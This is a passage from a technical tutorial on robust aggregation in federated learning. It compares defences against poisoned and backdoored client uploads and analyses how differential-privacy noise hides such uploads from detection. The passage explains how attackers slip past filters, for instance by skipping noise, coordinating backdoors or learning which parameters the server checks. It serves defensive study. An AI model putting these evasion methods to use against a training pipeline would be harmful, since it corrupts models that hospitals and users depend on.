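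Filtering removes a bad upload's whole effect if the test catches it. It also produces an alarm that somebody can follow up, which is often the main purpose when the clients are hospitals. But a mistake discards an honest client's entire contribution, perhaps in every round. If the filter keeps excluding a children's hospital, the model will do badly on children, and overall accuracy may hardly drop.

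Limiting an upload's influence makes mistakes less harmful. An honest upload of twice the permitted length is clipped to half its size and still counts. But clipping alone doesn't reveal a broken scanner, and every malicious upload still has some influence.

Filtering and clipping work well together, because an upload that barely passes a filter otherwise enters the average at full strength. A reasonable order is to check validity, filter out the clear outliers, clip everything that remains, and then average. With phones, the filter can be fairly strict because losing one upload hardly matters. With ten hospitals, it may be better to alert a person and let clipping limit the damage in the meantime.

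### Why most comparisons need an honest majority

Suppose that four of the seven clients are malicious and send 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, while the honest ones send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With $f$ still set to 2, the malicious upload 5.1 scores 0.06. The honest upload 1.0 scores 16.02 because its nearest neighbours now include a malicious upload. Krum picks a malicious upload, and the median is 5.0.

No formula can fix this using only these seven numbers. They form one group of four and one group of three, and nothing in the values shows which group is honest, so the server has to assume that the larger one is. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) concludes that existing detection methods become ineffective once malicious clients are in the majority.

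Some rules need more than a bare majority of honest clients. With ten hospitals, Krum allows up to three to be malicious. Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then averages the values closest to the median, requires $n \ge 4f + 3$, so it allows only one.

Honest clients must also be the majority in each round, which random selection doesn't guarantee. If 25% of all clients are malicious and the server picks ten at a time, at least half of the group will be malicious in about one round in 13. With 100 clients per round, this almost never happens. Systems that pick few clients per round therefore need a larger safety margin than the overall percentage suggests.

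Accidents such as a bad app release can also put the healthy uploads in the minority. The server then needs a reference from outside the training round, such as clean data it holds or a record of earlier uploads.

### Direction and clustering

Distances mix up how far an upload goes and where it points. *Cosine similarity* measures only direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

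Cosine similarity equals 1 for uploads that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If a client reverses the sign of its upload, the length stays normal, but the reversed upload has a similarity of −1 with the honest one. Multiplying an upload by a hundred doesn't change its similarity to other uploads, so tests of direction still need clipping to limit length.

FLAME, a backdoor defence from 2022, combines the two:

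1. The server computes the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between every pair of uploads.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the uploads that point in similar directions. The server keeps the main group and drops the rest.
3. The server clips the remaining uploads to the median length and averages them.
4. It adds Gaussian noise to the result, in proportion to the median length, to wash out whatever remains of a backdoor.

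FLAME adds noise to the combined model in its last step, so the test runs on individual uploads without that noise. It assumes that most uploads are honest and that honest uploads point in broadly similar directions. Zhang and colleagues list it as also suitable for clients with different data, but honest clients with rare data can still fall outside the main group.

GShield learns what normal similarity looks like. For a number of opening rounds, which must be free of attackers, the server computes similarities between the clients' last-layer gradients, splits the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as honest. It records the average similarity $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ within that cluster. In later rounds, it accepts client $i$ only if

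$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{s} \le z,$$

where $\text{sim}_i$ is the client's similarity score and $z$ a threshold.

Sameera and colleagues tested it with 50 clients, half of them taking part in each round, on data that differed considerably between clients. The malicious clients mislabelled one class of images, and the researchers measured how often the final model still recognised that class. The table shows the results when 25% of clients were malicious, for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and EMNIST handwritten digits.

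| Rule | Clothing, 5 clean rounds | Clothing, 15 clean rounds | Digits, 5 clean rounds | Digits, 15 clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 80.5% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 88.8% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Median | 83.5% | 92.5% | 85.7% | 85.0% |
| FLAME | 85.0% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 86.7% |
| GShield | 92.3% | 94.0% | 97.9% | 88.4% |

GShield did best throughout, but its lead nearly vanished when the first 15 of 50 rounds were clean. With 5% malicious clients and five clean rounds, all five rules scored between 93% and 96% on clothing. The comparison did not include plain averaging, so it does not show how much damage the attack would have done without a defence. Clean opening rounds are also a strong assumption. A consortium of hospitals might supervise its first rounds closely, but a public app could have fake clients from the first day. If a scanner is already faulty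 during those rounds, its uploads become part of what the test treats as normal.

STAR-FL reduces the last-layer updates to two dimensions, splits them into two groups, and flags as suspicious the group whose members are more alike. The reasoning is that honest clients have different data, while backdoor attackers all train towards the same goal. GShield would tend to accept the group that STAR-FL flags. Which method suits a system depends on whether its honest clients differ from one another more than attackers would, so an operator should measure the spread of honest uploads in a pilot run before choosing.

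STAR-FL adds two more steps. It compares each upload with a running average of the same client's earlier ones, and flags the smaller group of clients whose similarity is unusual. Then it holds a vote on every parameter. If about as many uploads would increase the parameter as decrease it, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average. In the paper's text, the server removes clients flagged by both comparisons, but in the pseudocode it also removes clients flagged by only one, which is much stricter.

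With 30% malicious clients, this design reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 77.5% to 4.1%, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, attack success fell from 100% to 3.6% and accuracy from 92.3% to 90.0%. The vote seems to cause much of the accuracy loss. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, the two comparisons alone gave 78.0% accuracy and 4.2% attack success. Adding the vote reduced attack success to 3.2%, too small a gain to justify the drop in accuracy to 74.6%. Tabassum and Wu did not report the same breakdown at 30%, where the vote may be more useful.

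Clients had similar data in those tests. When their data differed strongly, attack success with 30% malicious clients rose to 20.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 42.7%. Some of that drop in accuracy comes from the differences in data, but there was no undefended model to show how much. The two-way split also produces two groups even when every client is honest. When clients' data differ, Tabassum and Wu let a statistical method choose the number of groups.

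DnC finds the direction along which uploads differ most and removes the uploads that lie farthest along it. It works on a random sample of the parameters to save time, and it needs an estimate of the number of malicious clients. *KeTS* (2025) ranks DnC and FLTrust among the strongest defences against model poisoning, and notes that attackers who optimise their uploads can get past Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

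### Agreement with the server's own data

FLTrust (2021) avoids the majority problem by giving the server a small clean dataset. In every round the server trains on this data itself and obtains its own update $g_0$. Each client's update $g_i$ gets a trust score equal to its cosine similarity with $g_0$, or zero if the similarity is negative:

$$S_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)).$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by trust:

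$$\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j} \sum_i S_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and $g_0 = (1, 0)$. A client that sends (1, 0) gets a score of 1. A client that sends (3, 4) gets 0.6, and its update is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). A third client sends (−10, 0) and gets a score of zero, so its update has no effect. The average weighted by score is (0.85, 0.30), which still points mostly along $g_0$.

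Under this rule, making an upload larger does not increase its influence, and reversed uploads have no effect. Random uploads do little harm because their similarity to $g_0$ is typically about 0.002 in a model with 199,210 parameters. Since the reference is the server's own update, the rule has no built-in limit on the number of malicious clients it can tolerate.

This test depends instead on the quality of the clean data. If a keyboard operator's samples contain only standard English, honest users who mix two languages will get low scores. Backdoors are also hard to detect this way, because a malicious client that trains well on the main task can agree with $g_0$ almost as much as an honest one. Khan and colleagues prefer defences that don't need a clean dataset, since a real operator may not have one. That objection is strong for private messages, but ten hospitals could more easily agree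 on a few hundred reviewed scans, used with consent and chosen to include patients from every hospital.

A server with clean data can also use a simpler test. It computes the new model's error with and without each upload, then removes the uploads that increase the error most. This measures harm directly and works even if most phones are running a broken release. However, it requires an extra evaluation for each client, and it can miss backdoors because ordinary test data will not contain the feature that triggers them.

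### Consistency over rounds

An honest client's uploads usually change gradually as the model improves. FLDetector (2022) uses this to predict each upload from the client's previous one:

$$\hat{g}_k^{\,t} = g_k^{\,t-1} + H^t (w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

The server uses past rounds to compute the matrix $H^t$, which estimates how gradients change when the model changes. With one parameter, a previous upload of 1.0, a model change of 0.2 and $H = -2$, the predicted upload is 0.6. An upload of 0.62 fits this prediction well, unlike one of −0.6. The server averages each client's prediction errors over several rounds and splits the clients into groups. If it finds a suspicious group, it removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training.

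FLANDERS, from Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, predicts all clients at once. It arranges their models as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_t$ and fits two matrices $A$ and $B$ to recent rounds, so that

$$\hat{\Theta}_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1} B.$$

$A$ describes how parameters affect one another, and $B$ does the same for clients. The server keeps the clients whose models lie closest to the prediction. For the digit network with 199,210 parameters, $A$ would have about 40 billion entries, so FLANDERS uses a random sample of 500 parameters. Before the next prediction, the server replaces the flagged clients' models so they do not distort what counts as normal.

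Gabrielli and colleagues tested four attacks with 100 clients, all of whom took part in all 50 rounds. With 20% malicious clients, FLANDERS flagged every malicious client and no honest ones in three of the attacks. In the fourth, only 13% of the clients it flagged on MNIST (handwritten digits) were malicious, which is worse than picking at random. With 80% malicious clients, it made no mistakes, and accuracy on MNIST was between 75% and 84%, compared with 11% to 21% for plain averaging.

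In every run behind these figures, the share of flagged clients that were malicious equalled the share of malicious clients that were flagged. That can only happen if the server removes exactly as many clients as there are attackers. The server would not know this number in practice, although the paper presents FLANDERS as not needing it. Some of the models were also too weak to be useful. On CIFAR-100 with 20% malicious clients, accuracy with FLANDERS was 5% to 7%.

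FLDetector performed at chance level in the same experiments, with about 20% of its flags correct when 20% of clients were malicious. But the attackers changed from round to round, and FLDetector relies on a client's past behavior to judge its current behavior. The result is therefore weak evidence of how FLDetector would perform when the same few clients stay malicious.

FLANDERS can cope with a malicious majority because it compares uploads with those from earlier rounds, so the early rounds have to be sound. The first round has no history, and Gabrielli and colleagues recommend starting with a robust rule such as Krum. They also tested attackers who knew which 500 parameters the server was checking. On MNIST, accuracy was then lower with FLANDERS (65%) than with a plain average (78%). When the attackers had to guess the parameters, the plain average's accuracy changed little. The server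 should therefore keep its sample of parameters secret, and drawing a new one regularly seems prudent.

Any test that relies on each client's history suits hospitals far better than phones. Khan and colleagues call such defences incompatible with large groups of devices, since no client takes part in every round. *Centred clipping* is a partial substitute. It compares uploads with the previous round's *combined* result $v$, and limits how far each one may depart from it:

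$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - v)\,\min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\Big).$$

With $v = 1.0$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the method gives 1.14 for the seven example uploads. The server needs no record of any individual client, but the method assumes clients smooth their gradients over several steps before sending them.

A server could also monitor the training error that clients report. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, give less weight to a client whose error jumps or stays high without changing. In their test on MNIST, with five clients and one attacker, accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for a plain average. But the attacker manipulated only the reported error, and a plain average doesn't use that number, so the cause of the 41% is unclear. A malicious client can also report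 any error it chooses. The method makes more sense for detecting faults, because a hospital with a broken scanner has no reason to misreport its error.

### Behaviour of the resulting model

Two uploads can look similar as lists of numbers and still produce models that behave differently. DeepSight, another backdoor defence, examines the model that each client's upload would produce. It uses three measures:

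- how much the scores that the model predicts differ from one client to another;
- how strongly the client changed each output of the network, which hints at the mix of classes in its training data;
- the cosine distance between the clients' changes to the output layer's bias terms.

A client that trained mainly on backdoor examples concentrates its changes on a few outputs, while an honest client with varied data normally makes substantial changes to many. DeepSight labels a client as suspicious if its changes pass a threshold on unusually few outputs compared with the median client. It then groups similar clients and removes a whole group if enough of its members look suspicious. Deciding by group protects a lone honest client that looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues class DeepSight among the methods that assume clients have similar data. An honest clinic that treats only one disease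 would also change only a few outputs.

FedNIA (2025) needs no test data. The server feeds 100 random inputs into each client's model and records the average activity of every layer. A small neural network, trained to reproduce the activity of the current global model, then tries to reproduce each client's pattern. If its error for a client exceeds the average error by more than $\lambda$ standard deviations, the server leaves that client out. (The filter as printed in the paper keeps the clients *above* the threshold, evidently by mistake.)

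Hallaji and colleagues ran FedNIA with 50 clients, of whom 2% to 20% were malicious, on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It handled backdoors, wrong labels and corrupted images better overall than plain averaging, adaptive clipping and methods that add noise to the model. But it learned more slowly at first, because the detector also needs training.

Bad uploads can evade its threshold, as they can any threshold based on an average and a standard deviation, because they raise both numbers. If 20% of clients have the same large error and the rest have the same small one, the bad clients are exactly two standard deviations above the average, however large their error is. With $\lambda = 2$ the rule would catch none of them, and with $\lambda = 3$ it would miss even a group of 10%. Replacing the average with the median, and the standard deviation with a measure based on medians, largely removes this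 problem.

### Matching a test to the threat

Validity checks and clipping belong in every system whose server can read uploads. The table shows what to add for particular threats.

| Threat | Suitable test | What it requires | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs that produce missing or absurd values | Validity checks and clipping | A length limit from a pilot run | Wrong uploads of normal length |
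| A few phones that try to make the model worse | Clipping, then a trimmed mean or median | An honest majority in each round | Rare but honest data |
| Reversed uploads of normal length | Cosine similarity, as in FLAME or FLTrust | Broad agreement among honest clients, or clean data | Honest clients with unusual data |
| A group that trains the same backdoor | FLAME, STAR-FL or DeepSight, plus clipping | A pilot run to see how much honest uploads differ | Attackers who differ as much as honest clients do |
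| Wrong labels for one class | GShield, plus accuracy for each class | Attack-free opening rounds | Errors already present in those rounds |
| A hospital scanner that begins to fail | Comparison with that hospital's earlier uploads | The same clients in every round | Slow decline, and faults present from the start |
| A bad app release on most phones | Error on clean data with and without each upload, or FLTrust | A small, representative clean dataset | Groups that the clean data leave out |
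| Many fake clients | Stricter registration, then FLTrust | Clean data and some control over who joins | Backdoors that leave the main task intact |

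## Calculating and measuring how much noise hides

When clients add noise to their own uploads, every quantity that the tests above rely on changes. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) points out that clipping and noise alter the statistics that separate honest uploads from malicious ones, and that a rule that discards uploads alters the calculation behind the privacy guarantee. An operator can calculate much of the effect on those statistics before running any experiment.

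### A model with a million parameters

For example, if a model has $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ parameters, the clip bound is $C = 1$ and the noise scale is $\sigma = 1$, each client clips its upload to a length of at most 1, then adds an independent random number with standard deviation 1 to every coordinate. The squares of these million random numbers average about 1, so the noise has a length of about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$. The signal, meaning the clipped upload before noise is added, is at most about a thousandth as long.

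The table compares the most that the signals can contribute to four common measurements with the variation that noise alone causes.

| Measurement | Effect of the signals | Typical variation from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one upload | 0.0005 at most | 0.7 |
| Squared distance between two uploads | 4 at most | 2,800 |
| Cosine similarity of two uploads | 0.000001 at most | 0.001 |
| One coordinate, if the signal is spread evenly | 0.001 | 1 |

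The third row comes from two uploads with identical signals of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 1 before noise is added. Afterwards, the signals still contribute 1 to the dot product, but the noise contributes a random amount, typically around 1,000. Dividing by the product of the uploads' lengths, about 1,000,000, gives an expected similarity of 0.000001, with random variation of about 0.001. Comparing many pairs of uploads hardly helps. If ten malicious clients send the same signal, the average similarity over their 45 pairs still varies by about 0.00015, which is 150 times the expected similarity.

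Krum does no better, because its choice of the most central upload is nearly random. The squared distance between two noisy uploads is about 2,000,000, and even signals that point in opposite directions add only 4 to it.

The coordinate-wise median fails when the noise is much larger than the differences between clients, because the middle value then lands close to the average of the clients' true values. A minority of malicious clients that add the usual noise then has about as much influence as under a plain average, and the result is about 25% noisier.

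For cosine similarity, the effect of two identical signals of length $C$ is smaller than the chance variation by a factor of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \sqrt{d}}{C^2}.$$

This factor is 1,000 for the million-parameter model in the example and about 3,200 for a keyboard model with 10 million parameters. It is still 446 for the digit network, which has 199,210. To bring the factor down to 1 for the million-parameter model, the clients would have to reduce the noise scale from 1 to about 0.03.

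### A test that knows where to look

If the server knows which direction is suspicious, perhaps because it has trained a backdoored model of its own for comparison, it can ignore almost all of the noise. The server takes a vector $u$ of length 1 in that direction and computes $u \cdot y$ for each noisy upload $y$. The noise in $u \cdot y$ has a standard deviation of 1, however many parameters the model has.

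If an honest client's signal contributes 0 to $u \cdot y$ and a malicious client's contributes 1, the two signals differ by $C$. To flag 5% of honest uploads, the server sets its threshold at 1.645. It then flags a malicious upload only if the noise adds at least 0.645, which happens 26% of the time. So even with this unusual advantage, the server misses about three in four malicious uploads.

More rounds help if the same client makes the same shift every time. Averaging 16 of its uploads reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter but leaves the shift at 1. In general, for a shift of $\Delta$ in each of $T$ uploads and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the detection rate is

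$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{T}}{\sigma} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The table applies the formula to $\Delta = \sigma = 1$.

| Uploads from the same client | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 41% | 18% |
| 4 | 64% | 37% |
| 16 | 99% | 95% |

A phone in the Japanese keyboard project contributed about twice in the whole training run, so it would stay in the upper half of this table. A hospital that takes part in every round reaches the last row after 16 rounds. These figures are upper limits. If a client shifts the model half as much, the server has a 13% chance of detecting it from one upload at a 5% false alarm rate, and the direction that helps an attacker may change as the model trains. If instead malicious and honest signals point in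 opposite directions, they differ by $2C$, and the server reaches the 64% detection rate in the third row from a single upload.

Averaging a client's uploads also reduces that client's privacy. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, measure privacy by $\mu$, the number of standard deviations between the two cases an observer is trying to tell apart. They call $\mu = 0.5$ reasonably private, $\mu = 1$ borderline and $\mu = 3$ basically non-private. Catching 90% of malicious clients at a 1% false-alarm rate requires a $\mu$ of about 3.6. A server that can detect any shift of a given size this reliably can also tell apart two honest clients whose data differ by that much.

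### The limit that privacy sets on every test

The calculation above assumes Gaussian noise and one particular test. The definition of differential privacy directly implies a limit that covers all tests.

Under client-level privacy with local noise, the definition's inequality must hold for any two datasets that a client could have. Let $S$ be the set of noisy uploads that the check flags. Now put a malicious client's data on one side of the inequality and an honest client's on the other:

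$$\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{malicious}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{honest}] + \delta.$$

The left side is the detection rate, and the probability on the right is the false-alarm rate. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a check that flags 1% of honest uploads can flag at most about 2.7% of malicious ones. This limit holds even if the check uses clean data, the other clients' uploads or any amount of computing power. If the check uses several uploads from one client, $\varepsilon$ must cover all of them together.

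The limit also holds for each group of honest clients separately. If the check rarely flags one group of honest clients, it rarely flags malicious clients either.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that this inequality, together with a second one, is equivalent to differential privacy. The second inequality exchanges the roles of the two error rates:

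$$\Pr[\text{false alarm}] + e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{missed detection}] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The second inequality matters only when $\varepsilon$ is large. At $\varepsilon = 5$ and a 1% false alarm rate, the first inequality gives an upper bound of 148% on the detection rate, which is no limit, while the second gives 99.3%.

Detection can still be hard when the general limit is weak, because Gaussian noise usually hides more than its stated $\varepsilon$ guarantees. The last column below shows the detection rate of the best possible test, calculated using Dong and colleagues' exact conversion between $\mu$ and $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. It assumes a single upload and the largest difference that clipping allows, $2C$.

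| $\varepsilon$ | Noise scale | General limit at 1% false alarms | Best possible test against Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.5\,C$ | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | $2.8\,C$ | 20% | 5.4% |
| 5 | $1.8\,C$ | 99.3% | 11% |
| 10 | $1.0\,C$ | over 99.9% | 37% |

The million-parameter example, with $\sigma = C$, belongs in the last row. Judged by the usual tests, its noise seemed overwhelming, but it gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 10, which few people would call strong privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, even the best possible test would need about 180 uploads from the same client to catch 90% of malicious clients at a 1% false-alarm rate.

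### Where the limit does not apply

The limit assumes that a malicious client runs the clipping and noise steps correctly, but a client with altered software can skip them. If it adds no noise but stays within the clip bound, its upload has a length of at most 1 while the others have lengths near 1,000, so a simple length check will find it.

A client that skips *both* steps is more dangerous. The server can no longer enforce the original clip bound, because clipping a noisy honest upload to a length of 1 would shrink its signal a thousandfold. It has to set the limit a little over 1,000 instead, which lets the client send a signal almost a thousand times longer than any honest client may send. A check of length alone cannot distinguish such a poisoned upload from one that is mostly noise.

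Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved a related result for surveys and other statistics in which each user sends one privately randomised answer. Any such system is much easier to manipulate than one without the randomisation. When privacy is strong or the range of possible answers is large, a small fraction of users can completely hide the true distribution. The reason is similar to before. Each honest answer carries very little information, so the server has to give weight to faint signals, and a dishonest user can send a strong one. Cheu and colleagues also found that methods that are equally accurate when all users are honest differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing one.

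Record-level privacy weakens the limit in another way, because a malicious client may corrupt hundreds of records. Dong and colleagues proved that if one record has a privacy level of $\mu$, a group of $k$ records has a level of $k\mu$. Suppose the noise gives each record $\varepsilon = 1$, which corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 0.27. The highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms is then 2% for one poisoned record, 64% for ten and 99.9% for twenty.

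So a good test could still detect a heavily poisoned upload under record-level noise, but the tests people actually use may not.

### Six defences on noisy uploads

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing defences work when each client adds its own record-level noise. The researchers trained image and text classifiers with 120 clients, 30 of them in each round. Six of those 30 were malicious and poisoned half of their training data to try to insert a backdoor.

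The experiment compared malicious clients that added the prescribed noise with those that skipped it. The server used one of six defences. Krum (in the version that averages several uploads), FLAME and DeepSight work as described earlier. FreqFed groups uploads by their frequency components, MESAS applies six statistical measures, and FLShield lets other clients vote on each upload. For each defence, Li and colleagues recorded the *retention rate*, the share of uploads that the defence kept, separately for malicious and honest clients. An ideal defence would keep 0% of the malicious uploads and 100% of the honest ones.

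The effect of noise was clearest with DeepSight. On MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, with $\varepsilon = 5$ and clients whose data differed, DeepSight kept all of the honest uploads and only 4% of the malicious ones when the malicious clients added no noise. When they added noise, it kept all of both. The attack success rate, the share of backdoor test images that the model labelled as the attacker wanted, rose from 11% to 96%. The first figure is about the rate expected by chance with ten digits, and the second is almost the same as with no defence (97%).

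The table shows three other defences in the same setting at three privacy budgets.

| Defence | $\varepsilon$ | Noise added: malicious kept | Noise added: honest kept | Noise skipped: malicious kept | Noise skipped: honest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 41% | 56% | 98% | 42% |
| Krum | 5 | 36% | 57% | 98% | 42% |
| Krum | 10 | 23% | 60% | 97% | 42% |
| FLAME | 1 | 41% | 56% | 2% | 66% |
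| FLAME | 5 | 37% | 59% | 2% | 70% |
| FLAME | 10 | 10% | 76% | 4% | 78% |
| FreqFed | 1 | 42% | 56% | 97% | 42% |
| FreqFed | 5 | 7% | 69% | 98% | 42% |
| FreqFed | 10 | 6% | 77% | 99% | 42% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, FreqFed, FLAME and Krum all treated noisy malicious uploads almost like honest ones. As the noise decreased, the difference in treatment grew, first for FreqFed and then for FLAME. Krum improved the least, even though Li and colleagues gave it the true number of malicious clients.

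Filtering at $\varepsilon = 1$ also did more harm than good. FLAME discarded nearly half of the honest uploads, and the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 55%, while attack success fell only from 77% to 65%.

Krum and FreqFed did far worse against clients that *skipped* the noise. They kept nearly all of the malicious uploads and threw out more than half of the honest ones. For Krum, the distances explain why. Let $L$ be the squared length of the noise in one upload, and ignore the much smaller signals. Two noisy uploads are then about $2L$ apart in squared distance, a noisy and a noiseless one are about $L$ apart, and two noiseless ones are almost identical. With 30 uploads and six malicious clients, Krum adds up the distances to the 22 nearest neighbours:

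- A malicious client has 5 neighbours at a distance near 0 and 17 at $L$, for a score of $17L$.
- An honest client has 6 neighbours at $L$ and 16 at $2L$, for a score of $38L$.

Krum selects the uploads with the lowest scores, so it takes every malicious upload first. The retention rates imply that it kept 16 uploads per round. The six malicious uploads left room for ten of the 24 honest ones, or 42%, which matches the table. Krum would also select a faulty client's upload early if the client failed to add noise or sent only zeros.

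MESAS and FLShield gave little protection with or without noise. MESAS kept 88% of the malicious uploads with noise at $\varepsilon = 5$ and 89% without noise. FLShield kept fewer than half of all uploads, malicious or honest, so it lost training data without singling out the attackers.

Li and colleagues also compared the uploads in pairs. Without noise, malicious uploads pointed in similar directions to one another and away from the honest ones. With noise, the cosine similarities of all pairs clustered near zero and the distances became uniformly large, as in the million-parameter example.

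Noise and differences between honest clients both helped hide malicious uploads, especially from FLAME. When all clients had similar data, at $\varepsilon = 5$, FLAME and FreqFed kept only 2% of the malicious uploads, even though these contained noise. With the more varied data in the table, they kept 37% and 7% respectively. FLAME also kept a smaller share, 18%, when there were two malicious clients per round instead of six, and attack success was 14%, close to chance.

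The defences also failed partly because they compared whole uploads, in which the noise from every coordinate adds up. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each client held about 500, and a malicious client poisoned about 250 of them. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the noise in each training step was 10.7 times the bound on one image's gradient. If 250 poisoned gradients each reached that bound and pointed the same way, a test given that direction would detect them at 23 standard deviations. Real gradients were probably much shorter than the bound, so the true figure is lower. Still, record-level privacy did not make detection mathematically impossible here.

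The experiments with other data are less informative about detection, because few operators would deploy models as inaccurate as these. On a set of tweets, Krum kept 97% of the malicious uploads and FLAME kept 1%, whether or not the uploads contained noise. But the model chose between two answers and was right only 55% to 65% of the time, so it had learned little that a filter could recognise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy without a filter was between 26% and 36% in the later tests, even with the weak privacy of $\varepsilon = 20$.

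Li and colleagues then tested a coordinated attack that exploits the masking effect. Its success rate against the six defences averaged 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for malicious clients that simply added the noise and 51.9% for those that skipped it. An operator therefore can't assume that a backdoor weakened by ordinary noise will stay weak. The experiments did not cover client-level local noise, which would have to be much larger and should hide more.

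### Noise as a defence against backdoors

Earlier work had treated noise as a defence. In 2019, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested clipping and a little Gaussian noise on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each round involved 30 clients, one of them malicious. Clipping uploads to a maximum length of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. It rarely affected honest uploads, because 90% of them were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A looser limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor, but adding noise weakened it further. The researchers said their aim was to stop attacks, and the noise was too small to provide meaningful privacy.

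In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) then tested whether noise strong enough for privacy would also stop backdoors. They repeated the digit experiment with 2,400 clients, 24 per round, again with one attacker in every round. The attacker followed the rules and added noise like the other clients.

| Protection | Attack success | Accuracy on the main task |
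|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping at 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 5 and a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Local noise, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
| Local noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10% | 62% |
| Central noise, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38% | 83% |
| Central noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6% | 78% |

Both kinds of noise clearly weakened the backdoor. (Equal values of $\varepsilon$ in the local and central rows do not mean equal privacy, since the local noise protected single records and the central noise protected whole clients.) Clipping at 3 worked almost as well as the best noise and kept accuracy 12 points higher. Naseri and colleagues conclude that noise defends better than clipping, but their results support that only for the looser clip bound. If backdoors are the only concern, a well-chosen clip bound is the better tool, but noise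 also protects privacy, which clipping alone does not.

Other experiments from the same period were less encouraging. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the backdoor still worked under client-level noise if attackers made up at least 5% of the clients in a round, and the settings that stopped it also badly damaged the model's accuracy. The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tested a backdoor confined to a text model's parameters for rare words. Its success rate stayed near 75% even with enough noise to noticeably interfere with the main task.

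### How noise can weaken a backdoor and also hide it

These findings are consistent because the model receives the average of many uploads over many rounds, while the check has to evaluate each client separately.

Suppose 30 clients each add noise with $\sigma = 1$, and each malicious client also adds a signal of length 1 in the same direction. In the average, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{30} = 0.18$. One malicious client moves the average by $1/30 = 0.03$, which the noise easily hides. Six move it by 0.20, slightly more than the noise. Over 25 rounds, the signal grows 25-fold but the noise only fivefold, so the combined shift from six clients becomes 5.5 times the noise, although each individual upload remains as hard to judge as before. If 24 honest clients agree on what to learn, they move the average by 0.80 in one round, so the main task can survive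 noise that hides a single attacker's signal.

Li and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of malicious clients grew. At $\varepsilon = 5$, with noise as the only defence, attack success was 41% with two malicious clients per round, 82% with four and 97% with six. When the two malicious clients skipped the noise, success rose from 41% to 89%. Naseri and colleagues saw strong protection because they had one attacker among 24 clients, while Li and colleagues saw little because they had six among 30.

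Noise suppresses anything that only a few clients support, whether a backdoor or an uncommon dialect. Client-level privacy turns this into a guarantee. Let $S$ now be the set of final models that contain the backdoor. If the server clips every upload and adds central noise with $\varepsilon = 1$, and honest training would produce a model in $S$ in 1% of runs, then one malicious client can raise that to at most about 2.7%. This bound comes from the same inequality that limited the check, applied to the final model instead of the upload. The guarantee weakens quickly as attackers join, because the exponent grows with their number. With five malicious clients, the exponent is $5\varepsilon$ and the guarantee is practically useless.

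Central noise gives this protection without hiding the uploads from the server, and clients cannot opt out of it. Local noise hides each upload but protects the model only to the extent that attackers add the noise too. When Naseri and colleagues let malicious clients skip the local noise, the backdoor became more successful than with no protection. The honest clients were still clipping their gradients and adding noise, which reduced their influence on the model and gave the attackers more.

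## Designing a test that works on noisy uploads

A malicious client gains most by skipping the noise, but the server can then test whether its upload looks like noise. The server knows σ, so when the noise is much larger than the signal, it can predict almost exactly how an honest upload should be distributed. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a detector on this idea in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning*. Earlier designs tried to limit the influence of the noise, for instance by training on larger batches, but theirs makes noise dominate every honest upload.

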